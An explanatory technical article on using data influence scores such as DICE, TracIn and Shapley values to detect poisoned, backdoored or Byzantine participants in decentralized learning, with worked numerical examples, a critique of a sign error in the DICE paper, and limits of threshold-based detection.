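# Detecting malicious participants in decentralized learning with data influence scores

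## Decentralized learning, its attackers and the idea of data influence

In decentralized learning, many participants train machine learning models together without a central server. Each participant, or node, keeps its own data, trains a model on it and exchanges the model with a few other nodes, called its neighbours. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) reports growing use in healthcare, energy and finance, where participants often cannot pool their records. Participants don't have to trust a single operator, but every node takes in the models its neighbours send, and some of these may be harmful.

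An influence score estimates how much one participant's data or update changed another participant's model. The usual measure is the change in the model's loss, a number for how wrong its outputs are on a given set of examples. Researchers first developed such scores to trace a single model's behaviour back to its training examples. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to networks of nodes and proposed using the scores to identify malicious neighbours, among other uses. Whether the scores can identify them depends partly on what attackers do and partly on what the scores measure.

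### One round of training

A model's outputs depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes these numbers to lower the loss. In decentralized learning this happens in rounds:

1. Local update. Each node draws a sample of its own data and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that sample rises fastest. It then moves its parameters a small step the opposite way. The resulting change is the node's update.
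2. Exchange. Each node sends its new parameters to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Weighted average. Each node replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and the received ones. The mixing weight W(k,j) is the share that node j's model has in the average computed by node k. The mixing weights of one node add up to 1.

The next round starts from this average. Nodes can also average first and then apply the local step. Lian, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017) that the convergence analysis still holds in this order.

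Suppose five nodes, A to E, form a ring, so that each has two neighbours. The model has a single parameter whose best value is 1.0, and every mixing weight is one third. All five nodes start the round at 0.8. After local training, A holds 1.0, B 1.2, C 0.9 and D 1.1, while E, whose update is bad, holds 4.0. Each node then averages its value with those of its two neighbours. A and D, which are linked to E, get 2.07 and 2.00. B and C have no link to E and get 1.03 and 1.07, but they are protected for only one round. In the next round, B averages with A and C, and its value rises to 1.39 even without further training.

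In federated learning, by contrast, participants keep their data but a central server combines their updates. The server would average all five values and send 1.64 back to everyone. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a special case of the same procedure, with every node linked to every other and all mixing weights equal. The bad update reaches all participants at once, though in a more diluted form. The server can also compare all five values, so 4.0 stands out, whereas node A has only 1.2 and 4.0 to compare with its own 1.0. According to Biswas and colleagues, a main reason why defences built for a server transfer badly to decentralized learning is that each honest node has access only to its own neighbourhood, and its own data biases the statistics it computes there.

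Removing the server is attractive partly because it can reduce traffic at the busiest machine. That traffic grows with the number of participants when there is a server, but Lian and colleagues calculate that without one it grows only with the number of neighbours each machine has, which stays at two on a ring however large the ring is.

### Who may send a bad update

Some attackers corrupt only their training data. They may assign wrong labels to examples (label flipping) or add random noise to the inputs. They otherwise follow the protocol exactly, so they compute their updates correctly from the corrupted data.

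Others skip honest training and send whatever parameters they like, such as the 4.0 in the ring. A participant that may deviate from the protocol in any way, by fault or by intent, is usually called Byzantine, but Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, use the word only for attackers.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs with a certain trigger, while its accuracy on other inputs stays normal. In the experiments of Pham and colleagues, attackers made up 30% of a network of 100 or 150 nodes. They put a nine-pixel pattern on 20% of their images of handwritten digits, relabelled those images as 0 and otherwise followed the protocol. In most settings with attackers placed at random, the honest nodes classified clean digits about as well as in a network without attackers, so an evaluator who measured only loss on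 clean digits would have seen little sign of the attack. But the honest nodes classified 10 to 20% of the marked digits as 0, 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack.

A free-rider takes the benefits or rewards of training without doing the work, for instance by passing on a received model with small changes. Such an update may neither harm the model nor improve it much. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists papers on free-rider attacks going back to 2019.

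One party may also run several nodes, which is called a Sybil attack. *Power to the Clients* (2025) cites work on both the attack and its mitigation in federated learning. The attack can have a drastic effect on a node with few neighbours. If the owner of E also ran B, one party would control both of A's neighbours, and A could check them only against its own model.

Finally, an honest participant may have faulty or merely unusual data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) lists measurement error, labelling mistakes, population shift and rare cases as innocent sources of anomalous training data, alongside deliberate poisoning. These can be hard to tell apart from an attack, as two medical examples show.

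- Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, picked at random, the four remaining records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential ones, and three of the four pushed the prediction the wrong way. All four records were genuine.
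- Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, scored 22 British health centres by their contribution to a model that predicts colon cancer. The Nottingham centre came out as clearly harmful. In the general population, age was the strongest predictor, whereas in Nottingham healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou offer this difference in population as a hypothesis, which they did not test further.

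Backdoor detectors face the same difficulty. A node whose data comes mostly from one class sends updates that push other models towards predicting that class. Biswas and colleagues found that a neighbour working alone can easily mistake this effect for a backdoor.

### Influence as a leave-one-out question

The basic definition of influence is a comparison between two models. How would the loss on the test data differ without this contribution? As a formula:

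score = (test loss with the contribution) − (test loss without it)

With the subtraction in this order, which Zhu and colleagues also use, a positive score means that the contribution raised the loss and so did harm, while a negative score means that it helped. The contribution may be a single training example, a participant's whole dataset or one update in one round. The test data is whatever examples the receiver or evaluator uses to measure the effect, and the score holds only for those examples.

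In the ring, let the test loss be the squared distance of the parameter from 1.0. After A averages with B and E, its parameter is 2.07 and its loss is 1.14. If A had left out E, its parameter would be 1.1 and its loss 0.01, so the score of E is 1.14 − 0.01 = +1.13. If A had left out B instead, its parameter would be 2.5 and its loss 2.25, so the score of B is 1.14 − 2.25 = −1.11.

B scores well only because it dilutes E's value. B's own value of 1.2 was worse than A's, and A would have done best with neither neighbour. A leave-one-out score therefore depends on who else contributed, and a mediocre participant can get an excellent score if another participant is terrible.

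### Four ways to estimate it

The most direct method is retraining. The evaluator trains once with everyone and then once more without each participant in turn, and compares the losses. This works for any type of model, but n contributions require n + 1 complete training runs. Because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, two runs on identical data can also give different results on the same test example. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the evaluator must then average over many runs, and that halving the error takes about four times as many. The direct loss comparison made for node A above needs much less computation. The receiver evaluates its average with and without one update, which requires no further training but captures only the update's immediate effect, not its effect in later rounds.

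Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang took the technique from robust statistics. They calculate how the trained parameters would shift if one training example z counted slightly more, and then how that shift would change the loss on a test example:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(test) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. Removing the example amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which is not true of neural networks. In a test on a network that had not finished training, predicted and actual changes in loss still correlated at 0.86, but the network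 had only 2,616 parameters. The method faces two further obstacles in decentralized learning. H depends on everyone's training data, which no node has, and a participant contributes many examples at once, whereas the method holds only for changes small enough to leave the model nearly the same. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a group of examples, such as all the patients from one hospital.

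TracIn follows the training process instead of its end point. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (other papers cite the work as Pruthi and colleagues), start from the fall in test loss at each step that uses a given example. For a small step this fall is approximately

η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

where η is the step size. If the two gradients agree in direction, learning from the example also lowers the test loss; if they oppose each other, it raises it. TracIn adds up these products over all steps in which the example took part. Since storing every step is impractical, the working version uses a handful of saved checkpoints, at some cost in accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends the sum from one example to a whole dataset,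 which is what scoring a participant requires, and warns that outliers with very large gradients receive exaggerated scores.

The approximation holds only for a small step, which matters when the sender is hostile. At the starting value of 0.8, the test loss in the ring falls as the parameter grows, and E's update increases the parameter. An evaluator using the gradient at that point would predict that E's contribution lowers A's loss by 0.43, which is impossible because the loss at 0.8 is only 0.04. E's update moves the parameter in the right direction but overshoots. The approximation is far better on ordinary training steps. For a small network on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.978 between the approximation and the true change in loss. They also tested TracIn on an image dataset in which they had given 10% of the examples wrong labels. More than 80%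 of the mislabelled images appeared in the top fifth of the ranking, against less than half for the rival methods. However, that ranking used the influence of each example on its own loss, so the result does not show that ranking examples by their harm to other people's test data would find the same images.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, accounts for the dependence on other participants that made B look so good. It is a participant's average marginal contribution over all possible groups of the other participants. Node A has two neighbours, B and E, which can be added in two orders. E raises the loss by 2.25 if it comes first and by 1.13 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is +1.69. B raises the loss by 0.01 if it comes first and lowers it by 1.11 if it comes after E, so its value is −0.55. The two values add up to 1.14, exactly the increase in loss that the neighbours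 caused together. Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula, up to a constant factor, from three fairness conditions: a source that never changes the result receives zero, two sources with identical effects receive the same value, and values for separate test examples add up. The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every additional participant. In practice, evaluators sample random orders and stop each one once further additions hardly change the result.

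Ghorbani and Zou also compared Shapley values with leave-one-out scores on three datasets with deliberately wrong labels. Inspecting examples in order of Shapley value found the mislabelled ones early in every case. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably with one of the three models but were little better than random inspection with the other two. Leave-one-out also handles near-duplicates poorly. Garima and colleagues observe that deleting one of them from a training set is likely to change nothing, even though together they matter. The same should hold for a party that submits the same bad data through several nodes, since each node may look harmless when removed alone.

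The sign convention for influence scores differs between sources, even for the same method. For example, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses Koh and Liang's formula with the sign reversed.

| Source | Score | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | leave-one-out | harmful |
| Koh and Liang | influence function | harmful |
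| *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* | influence function, reversed | supports the prediction |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | leave-one-out | helpful |
| Garima and colleagues | TracIn | helpful |
| Ghorbani and Zou | Shapley value | helpful |

From here on, positive means harmful unless the text points out a source's opposite sign.

### Harm, malice and exclusion

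A node that obtains a high score for a neighbour faces three separate questions:

- Was this update harmful?
- Is its sender malicious?
- Should the receiver exclude the sender, or only give it less weight?

An influence score measures only harm on the chosen test data, so it cannot establish malice, which depends on intent. The Nottingham centre scored as harmful without any sign of bad intent. A free-rider or a participant who plants a backdoor can also have bad intent and still score near zero. The literature does not always distinguish harm from malice. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as identifying malicious neighbours, but those neighbours were nodes with randomly flipped labels or noisy inputs. An honest node with a broken labelling script could have produced the same data.

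How a node should respond to a suspicious sender depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. Biswas and colleagues propose ARGUS, a backdoor defence in which a node responds in stages. It can reject a single update and keep the sender. After several confirmed rejections in a row, it treats the sender as a suspect and ignores its updates by default. It ejects the sender permanently only if enough further rejections follow within a set number of rounds. Otherwise, it trusts the sender again.

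Reducing a participant's weight is often milder than excluding it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier for skin lesions on images from a web search, dropped the images with harmful scores and weighted the rest by their value. Accuracy on expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%, though the experiment did not separate the effect of the weighting from that of the removal. Neither step required a judgement about who had supplied the bad images. Exclusion is riskier when a node has few neighbours. If node A cut off B by mistake and kept E, it would end the round at 2.5 instead of 2.07.

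## How a node estimates the influence of its neighbours

Before a node can drop a neighbour or reduce its weight, it needs a score it can compute during training. Retraining, influence functions and TracIn measure effects on a single model, but in a decentralized network one node's update changes several models, some only after further rounds. Zhu and colleagues built DICE (short for "data influence cascade") for this situation. The closest earlier work they found, a 2022 method by Terashita and Hara, does not follow influence from node to node as training proceeds.

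DICE measures an update by its effect on the nodes that receive it. Zhu and colleagues justify this with the management writer Peter Drucker's principle that the customer, not the supplier, determines what a product is worth. In their comparison, a node that sends its model is the supplier and its neighbours are the customers.

### Removing one local step

Suppose node j trains on an example in one round and then sends its new model to node k. DICE compares this with a hypothetical round in which j skips the training step and sends the model it held at the start of the round, while everything else stays the same.

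The full definition adds up two kinds of effect. One is the change in test loss at j itself, after the step compared with before. The other is the change at each neighbour, after averaging. Each node's change counts with a weight q, the share of that node's loss in the joint objective of the network, and the q of all nodes add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues call the sum the one-hop ground-truth influence, where a hop is one link in the network. A node that wants to judge a neighbour needs only the part of the sum that concerns itself. It can derive an estimate of that part as follows:

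1. Node j starts the round with parameters θ(j) and holds θ*(j) after its local step. The difference is Δ(j) = θ*(j) − θ(j).
2. Node k computes its average, θ′(k) = W(k,j) θ*(j) + the other models, each with its own mixing weight.
3. Without j's step, the average would have been W(k,j) θ(j) + the same other models.
4. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the other models and leaves W(k,j) Δ(j). Up to here the calculation is exact.
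5. For a small change in parameters, the change in loss is approximately the gradient times the change. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The score is therefore approximately W(k,j) ∇L(test, k) · Δ(j), where ∇L(test, k) is the gradient of k's test loss after averaging.
6. If j uses plain gradient descent, its step is Δ(j) = −η ∇L(train, j), with η the learning rate.

Putting the last two steps together gives

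score of j at k ≈ −η W(k,j) ∇L(train, j) · ∇L(test, k)

Zhu and colleagues multiply this by q(k) and call the result the proximal influence of j on k. It closely resembles the product that TracIn sums, but the sign convention differs, the two gradients come from different models, and the mixing weight scales the result because only that share of j's step reaches k.

With plain gradient descent, the step is proportional to the sum of the examples' gradients, so the estimate for a batch is the sum of the estimates for its examples, and k does not have to process them one by one. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient non-linearly, so the estimates generally do not add up this way, but k can still score the complete step by using Δ(j) directly.

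### A worked example

Suppose a model has three parameters. Node k's test gradient is (1, 0.5, 0), the learning rate is 0.1 and each neighbour's mixing weight is 0.2. This example leaves out the weight q for now.

An honest neighbour has the training gradient (0.8, 0.6, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the score is −0.1 × 0.2 × 1.1 = −0.022. Node k's test loss is about 0.022 lower than if this neighbour had not trained in this round.

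A neighbour with flipped labels has the gradient (−0.6, −0.2, 0). The dot product is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7 and the score is +0.014, which means the neighbour's step raised k's loss.

In a network of 32 nodes with equal q, both scores shrink to 1/32 of these values. Since q(k) is the same for all of k's neighbours, it never changes their order, but the mixing weight can. If k gave the neighbour with flipped labels a weight of only 0.05, that neighbour's score would fall to +0.0035 even though its data is just as bad. A node should therefore divide by the mixing weight when comparing the quality of its neighbours' data, but leave the weight in when measuring how much damage it suffered.

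The test gradient is zero for the third parameter, so a neighbour's score doesn't depend on what it does to this parameter. For example, a training gradient of (0.8, 0.6, 5) would also give a score of −0.022.

### Influence over several hops

To capture an update's effects after the first round, Zhu and colleagues extend the definition to nodes r hops away. They measure the effect on a node s hops away after s rounds, because the update takes that long to reach it.

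The estimate follows the same derivation with one addition. Between receiving j's change and passing it on, node k trains on its own data. The change has moved k's parameters, so k's gradient is also slightly different from what it would have been. To first order, the local step multiplies the change by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and H is the Hessian of k's training loss. Node l then averages with weight W(l,k). For a path from j through k to l, the score is approximately

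q(l) × W(l,k) W(k,j) × ∇L(test, l) · (I − ηH) Δ(j)

For longer paths, each further hop adds one mixing weight and one factor (I − ηH). The complete score adds up all paths of up to r hops. Its parts have the following meaning:

- Δ(j) is the original change that j's data made to j's model.
- The product of the mixing weights is the share of this change that arrives by the given path.
- The curvature factors (I − ηH) describe how training at the nodes in between alters the change on its way.
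- The test gradient converts what arrives into a change in loss at the destination.

In the ring of five nodes, every mixing weight is one third, so a path of two hops carries 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a change. E's bad step moved its parameter from 0.8 to 4.0, a change of 3.2. One round later, the value of B, two hops away, was 1.39 instead of 1.03. The difference of 0.36 is a ninth of 3.2.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that influence decays exponentially with each additional hop. The product of the mixing weights along a single path does decay this way, as long as the weights stay well below 1, but the number of paths also grows. In the ring, the weights a node's model receives across all averages also add up to 1, so averaging spreads a change over more nodes without reducing the total. If no node trained any further, B would hold 1/9 of E's change after two rounds, 4/27 after three and eventually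 one fifth, like every other node.

Training at the nodes usually makes the total shrink. With a single parameter, the curvature factor is 1 − ηh, where h is the second derivative of the loss. For the squared distance used in the ring, h is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each local step reduces the disturbance to 80% of its size. But training enlarges the disturbance where the loss curves downwards, because h is negative there. It also enlarges the disturbance if ηh exceeds 2, and in that case reverses its direction.

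The influence of a batch of data also depends on which node trains on it. Zhu and colleagues designed a network with one dominant node, whose model had large weights in other nodes' averages, and two less dominant ones. They computed the one-hop score of the same batch at different nodes, and the dominant nodes had much higher scores. This result is partly built into the calculation, because the estimate contains the mixing weights as factors, but it still means that the same bad data does more harm if a well-connected node trains on it.

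A node cannot compute the score over several hops by itself. It would need the test gradients of distant nodes, the Hessians of the nodes in between and all mixing weights along the path. Zhu and colleagues recommend the one-hop version for practical use because it takes less computation.

### A sign error in the published formula

Anyone who wants to implement DICE has to check the sign of the formula first. The paper's Proposition 1 gives the one-hop estimate for any optimizer, with Δ(j) in place of the gradient. Its term for a neighbour k reads

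−q(k) W(k,j) ∇L(test, k) · Δ(j)

Here Zhu and colleagues define Δ(j) as the new parameters minus the old ones, and with this definition the minus sign is wrong. Their proof expands the loss and gets positive terms for both j and k, as in step 5 above. The minus sign appears only in the last line, where they combine the terms. The version of the paper with the header of ICLR 2025, the machine learning conference where it appeared, has the minus sign in both the proposition and the proof.

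The likely cause is that Δ(j) stands for both the gradient and the change in parameters. If it were the gradient, the step would be −ηΔ(j), and the minus sign would be correct. The proofs for two or more hops treat it as the gradient and include the factor η, but the text still defines it as new minus old parameters. Under that definition, the formula for several hops has the wrong sign and counts the learning rate twice. The definition of proximal influence uses the training gradient explicitly and has the correct sign. The theorem also assigns each curvature factor to the node at the receiving end of a link, whereas the derivation assigns it to the node that trained before sending.

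The error can reverse a node's judgement of its neighbours. In the worked example, the honest neighbour's step is −0.1 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (−0.08, −0.06, 0). Proposition 1 gives this neighbour a score of +0.022 and the neighbour with flipped labels a score of −0.014. If a node used these scores with the paper's rule that high scores indicate harm, it would suspect the honest neighbour and trust the one with flipped labels.

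On the paper's project page, Zhu and colleagues use the opposite convention. They define influence as the loss without the contribution minus the loss with it, so a positive value means that the data helped. The minus sign in front of Δ(j) is correct under this convention, and they suggest excluding neighbours with influence below zero. The page's version of Proposition 1 also omits the mixing weight and adds a factor η that should not be there if Δ(j) is the complete step.

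### How accurate the estimate is

To test the approximation, Zhu and colleagues removed one batch of data from one node in one round and compared the resulting change in loss with the one-hop estimate. Each of their plots contains 30 such comparisons.

The researchers used networks of 16 and 32 nodes, arranged either in a ring or in an exponential graph, where each node is linked to the nodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away. In most tests, each node trained a small, three-layer model for five passes over 512 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, three standard collections of small pictures. At the usual batch size of 128, this is only 20 training steps. The researchers also tried batches of 16 and 64, a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and longer training of 10 to 30 passes with 8,192 images per node.

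Zhu and colleagues report that the estimates closely tracked the true values in all these settings, and more closely on the two CIFAR datasets than on Tiny ImageNet. They describe the agreement in words and plots, but their text gives no correlation coefficient. The tests support the Taylor expansion for a single ordinary training step, but they don't cover the estimate over several hops or an update's effect on the finished model.

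The estimate should agree well with the true influence in these conditions, because averaging makes the change at the receiver smaller than the sender's step. On a ring with equal weights, only a third of the step reaches the receiver. However, a Byzantine neighbour can send a step of any size, and the error grows with the square of the change. For E's step in the ring, the test gradient at A after averaging is 2.13, so the estimate is 1/3 × 2.13 × 3.2 = +2.28, twice the true value of +1.14.

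DICE at least gets the sign right here, unlike TracIn in the earlier example, because it takes the gradient after the bad update has arrived, when the overshoot is already visible. For any convex loss, this estimate is never lower than the true score, so a harmful step always has a positive score. A helpful step can also have a positive score if it is large enough. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so neither rule is certain to hold for them.

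Other research has examined how unreliable influence estimates can be in deep networks, including *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*, a 2021 conference paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi that Zhu and colleagues cite. Evidence against influence functions does not automatically count against one-hop DICE. Unlike those functions, one-hop DICE needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a fully trained model, because it deals with a single step whose direct effect on the average is known exactly.

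The more recent paper *Rescaled Influence Functions*, by Rubinstein and Hopkins, reports that influence functions are often imprecise for models whose number of parameters is at least proportional to the number of training examples, as is common for neural networks. For these models, influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, and removing a malicious participant usually means removing many at once. The result concerns retraining without the examples, so it does not show that DICE underestimates the effect of a single step. It is still a reason not to treat a first-order, one-hop score as a measure of the total damage over the whole of training.

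Influence can also change direction during training. According to Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, current attribution methods treat the influence of one example on another as fixed, but networks learn in distinct stages. They predicted that influence can peak sharply or switch sign when a model passes from one stage to the next. They confirmed this in a toy model that gradually learned a hierarchy of concepts, and also found such changes in language models at the level of single tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

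DICE computes a new score in every round, so it can follow changes of this kind. But the same data may be useful in one round and harmful in another even if the sender's behaviour doesn't change, so a single positive score is weak evidence against a neighbour. On their project page, Zhu and colleagues sum the proximal influence over rounds, which reduces the effect of a brief reversal. The sum also hides an attacker who sends good updates for a long time and a harmful one at the end, unless the node also checks individual rounds.

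### What the receiver has to know

To compute the proximal influence of j, node k needs its own weight q(k), the mixing weight W(k,j), its own test gradient and j's training gradient. Zhu and colleagues state that k has access to all four under their protocol. As written, however, the protocol has each node send only the parameters it has after local training, not its gradient or the parameters it started from.

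Zhu and colleagues argue in a footnote that nodes can share gradients as well as parameters, and that this does not significantly reduce privacy because a participant can reconstruct its neighbours' gradients from the shared parameters anyway. They cite research by Mrini and colleagues (2024) on attacks that reconstruct training data. On the project page, Zhu and colleagues add that the score requires no additional communication.

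Whether k can recover j's step from the model j sent depends on the network. To do so, k must know the model j started from, which is an average of models that k may never have seen. If every node is linked to every other and the mixing weights are public, k can calculate this average itself. On a ring, k lacks the models it needs to calculate it. In federated learning, the server already knows the starting model because it sent that model out.

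Using the model that a neighbour sent one round earlier as a substitute can give an honest node a misleading score. In the ring, D sent C the value 1.1 in the first round and then averaged with E, which brought D to 2.00. Suppose all honest nodes now take one gradient step on the squared distance from 1.0, with a learning rate of 0.1. D moves from 2.00 to 1.80, a step of −0.2 towards 1.0. C has received only the values 1.1 and 1.8 from D, so it calculates a step of +0.7. That step scores +0.14, while D's real step scores −0.04, so C would treat D as harmful because of a change that came from E.

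Node k can ask its neighbours to send their gradients or starting points along with their models, but a dishonest neighbour can send false ones. The neighbour with flipped labels in the worked example might send its poisoned model with the gradient (0.8, 0.6, 0), which it could have computed on clean data. Node k would then record a score of −0.022 instead of +0.014.

A dishonest neighbour can still deceive node k when k asks for both the gradient and the starting point. Node k could check that the starting point minus 0.1 times the gradient equals the model it received. The sender can pass this check by adding 0.1 times the reported gradient, (0.08, 0.06, 0), to the model it is about to send and reporting the result as its starting point. Node k has nothing to compare this starting point with. Even a correct calculation from the reported data therefore gives a reliable score only if the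 neighbour is honest or k can obtain the starting point from another source.

The reciprocity factor, which Zhu and colleagues also define, has the same weakness. It is the ratio of two neighbours' influence on each other, and a value near 1 indicates a balanced exchange. To compute it, a node needs its neighbour's test gradient, which only that neighbour can supply.

### Removing the last step or the whole model

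Even with truthful reports, the DICE score covers only the sender's latest step. It compares that step with a case where the sender contributes its model from the start of the round, which already includes any earlier damage. A node that has poisoned its model can therefore stop training, keep sending the same parameters and score zero each time.

Alternatively, node k can remove the neighbour's whole model from the average and scale up the remaining weights to add up to 1, as in the earlier leave-one-out calculation for node A. This requires nothing from the sender beyond the model k has already received. The two methods can give opposite results, as the ring example shows. In the ring's second round, E ignores the models it received and repeats 4.0 without training, while the honest nodes take the gradient step described above. The scores in the table are exact differences in loss.

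| Round | Sender and receiver | What the sender did | Last step removed | Whole model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E to A | sent the bad value 4.0 | +1.14 | +1.13 |
| 1 | B to A | trained and slightly overshot | +0.27 | −1.11 |
| 2 | E to A | repeated 4.0 without training | 0 | +1.48 |
| 2 | D to C | trained honestly from a value that E had distorted | −0.04 | +0.08 |

Removing the last step misses E entirely in the second round. It also gives B a positive score in the first round, because E had already pushed A's average above the best value, so any further increase did harm. Removing the whole model detects E in both rounds and gives B a good score, but it makes D look harmful. D had only passed on part of E's value, and its own training had reduced the damage.

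The right comparison depends on the decision the node has to make. To protect its model in this round, C should give D less weight, whichever node caused the problem. To determine whether D trains on bad data, C should look at D's own step, which is better evidence if C can obtain it. If C permanently excluded D on the basis of D's whole model, it would be excluding D for having E as a neighbour.

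The methods also differ in how much computation they need. To compare losses exactly, a node with d neighbours evaluates its average on the test data d + 1 times, once with all neighbours and once with each one left out. The Taylor expansion instead needs one dot product per neighbour and a single test gradient, which by a common rule of thumb takes about as much computation as three evaluations.

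The expansion works for whole models too. If k leaves out j and scales up the other weights, its parameters change by an amount that it can calculate from the average θ′(k) and the received model θ*(j) alone. The score is then approximately

W(k,j) / (1 − W(k,j)) × ∇L(test, k) · (θ*(j) − θ′(k))

For node A in the first round, this gives estimates of +2.06 for E and −0.92 for B. The signs match those of the exact values, +1.13 and −1.11, but the estimate for E is much too high because E's contribution is too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate.

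| Method | Computation for d neighbours | Extra data from each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Last step removed, exact | d + 1 evaluations | gradient or starting point |
| Last step removed, estimated (DICE) | one test gradient, d vector products | gradient or starting point |
| Whole model removed, exact | d + 1 evaluations | none |
| Whole model removed, estimated | one test gradient, d vector products | none |

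The extra data is as large as the model itself, so sending it every round roughly doubles the traffic. For a node with two neighbours, the estimate saves almost no computation, because the three evaluations in the exact comparison take about as much computation as the one gradient in the estimate. With five neighbours it saves about half, and with 31, as in a fully connected network of 32 nodes, about nine tenths. On sparse networks, a node can therefore usually run the exact comparison, which also avoids the errors that large steps from malicious nodes cause in the estimate.

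## What theory says an influence score can and cannot reveal

Zhu and colleagues take a high influence score as a sign that a neighbour is malicious. This inference can fail because malicious updates do not always raise the test loss and honest ones sometimes do.

### Two senders that a threshold gets wrong

In the worked example with node k, whose test gradient is (1, 0.5, 0), a neighbour's score is −0.02 times the dot product of this gradient with the neighbour's training gradient. Now suppose k has two more neighbours:

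- An honest node has unusual data, for instance because it is a clinic that mostly treats children. Its gradient is (−0.2, 0.3, 0), the dot product is −0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05 and the score is +0.001.
- A malicious node plants a backdoor. Its gradient is (0.8, 0.6, 5), where the 5 comes from the examples with the trigger. The third parameter still doesn't affect the score, which is −0.022.

| Sender | Training gradient | Score | Flagged at a threshold of zero |
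|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.022 | no |
| Honest, unusual data | (−0.2, 0.3, 0) | +0.001 | yes |
| Flipped labels | (−0.6, −0.2, 0) | +0.014 | yes |
| Backdoor | (0.8, 0.6, 5) | −0.022 | no |

A threshold of zero misclassifies two of the four senders. Raising it to 0.005 would clear the honest node with unusual data and still flag the node with flipped labels. But no threshold can flag the backdoored node and clear the ordinary honest node, because their scores are identical. Nor can a threshold reliably separate unusual data from flipped labels, because an honest node with data unusual enough to produce the gradient (−0.6, −0.2, 0) would get the same score as the node with flipped labels.

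An attacker can also send genuine updates copied from someone else. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested an attack in which 5 of 25 participants copied the updates of one honest participant. Any score computed from an update alone is the same for the copies and the original, yet the copying gives one participant's data six times its normal weight. The server took the median of each parameter, a common defence. The model reached 91% accuracy when all participants had similar images of handwritten digits, but only 64% when they had different digits. Plain averaging, with no defence, reached 93% when participants had different digits.

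### Blame on the wrong node

Because scores scale with the mixing weight, a threshold of 0.005 catches the neighbour with flipped labels at a weight of 0.2 but misses it at 0.05, where its score is only +0.0035. A threshold of 0.003 would catch it at either weight, but would also flag the honest node with unusual data if k gave that node a weight of 0.8, where its score would be +0.004. Scores also shrink when the learning rate falls, as it usually does during training, so a threshold that suits the first rounds may flag almost no nodes later.

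Harm can also come from nodes that k has no link to. Suppose an honest node j is a neighbour of k, and the node with flipped labels is a neighbour of j. Both links have a weight of 0.2. One round later, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the bad step reaches k through j. If we ignore the training in between, this raises k's loss by 0.0028. If j had four such neighbours, the harm would be 0.0112 per round, about half the benefit of j's own training step.

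If k removes only j's last step to compute the score, j gets the correct score for its own training, −0.022, but the 0.0112 does not appear in any neighbour's score. If k removes j's whole model, the harm counts against j, just as E's bad value counted against D in the ring. To trace the harm to its source, k would need information from j about j's neighbours, which k cannot verify.

### How many of the flagged participants are malicious

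Even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest participants than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and a test flags 90% of the malicious participants and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 45 attackers and about 48 honest participants. If there were only 10 attackers, it would flag 9 of them and about 50 honest participants. With 50 attackers, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for nine out of ten flagged participants to be malicious.

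Repeating the test every round excludes more honest participants if a single flag leads to exclusion. If the errors are independent from round to round, 64% of the honest participants, or about 610, receive at least one false flag within 20 rounds. A rule that requires flags in at least 5 of the 20 rounds catches practically all 50 attackers and only two or three honest participants.

This improvement depends on the errors being independent from round to round, as they are when they come from the random choice of training examples. If the errors come from lasting differences between participants' data, the test flags the same 48 honest participants in every round, and the stricter rule excludes all of them. The test may also miss the same five attackers every time, for instance because the test data do not cover what they do.

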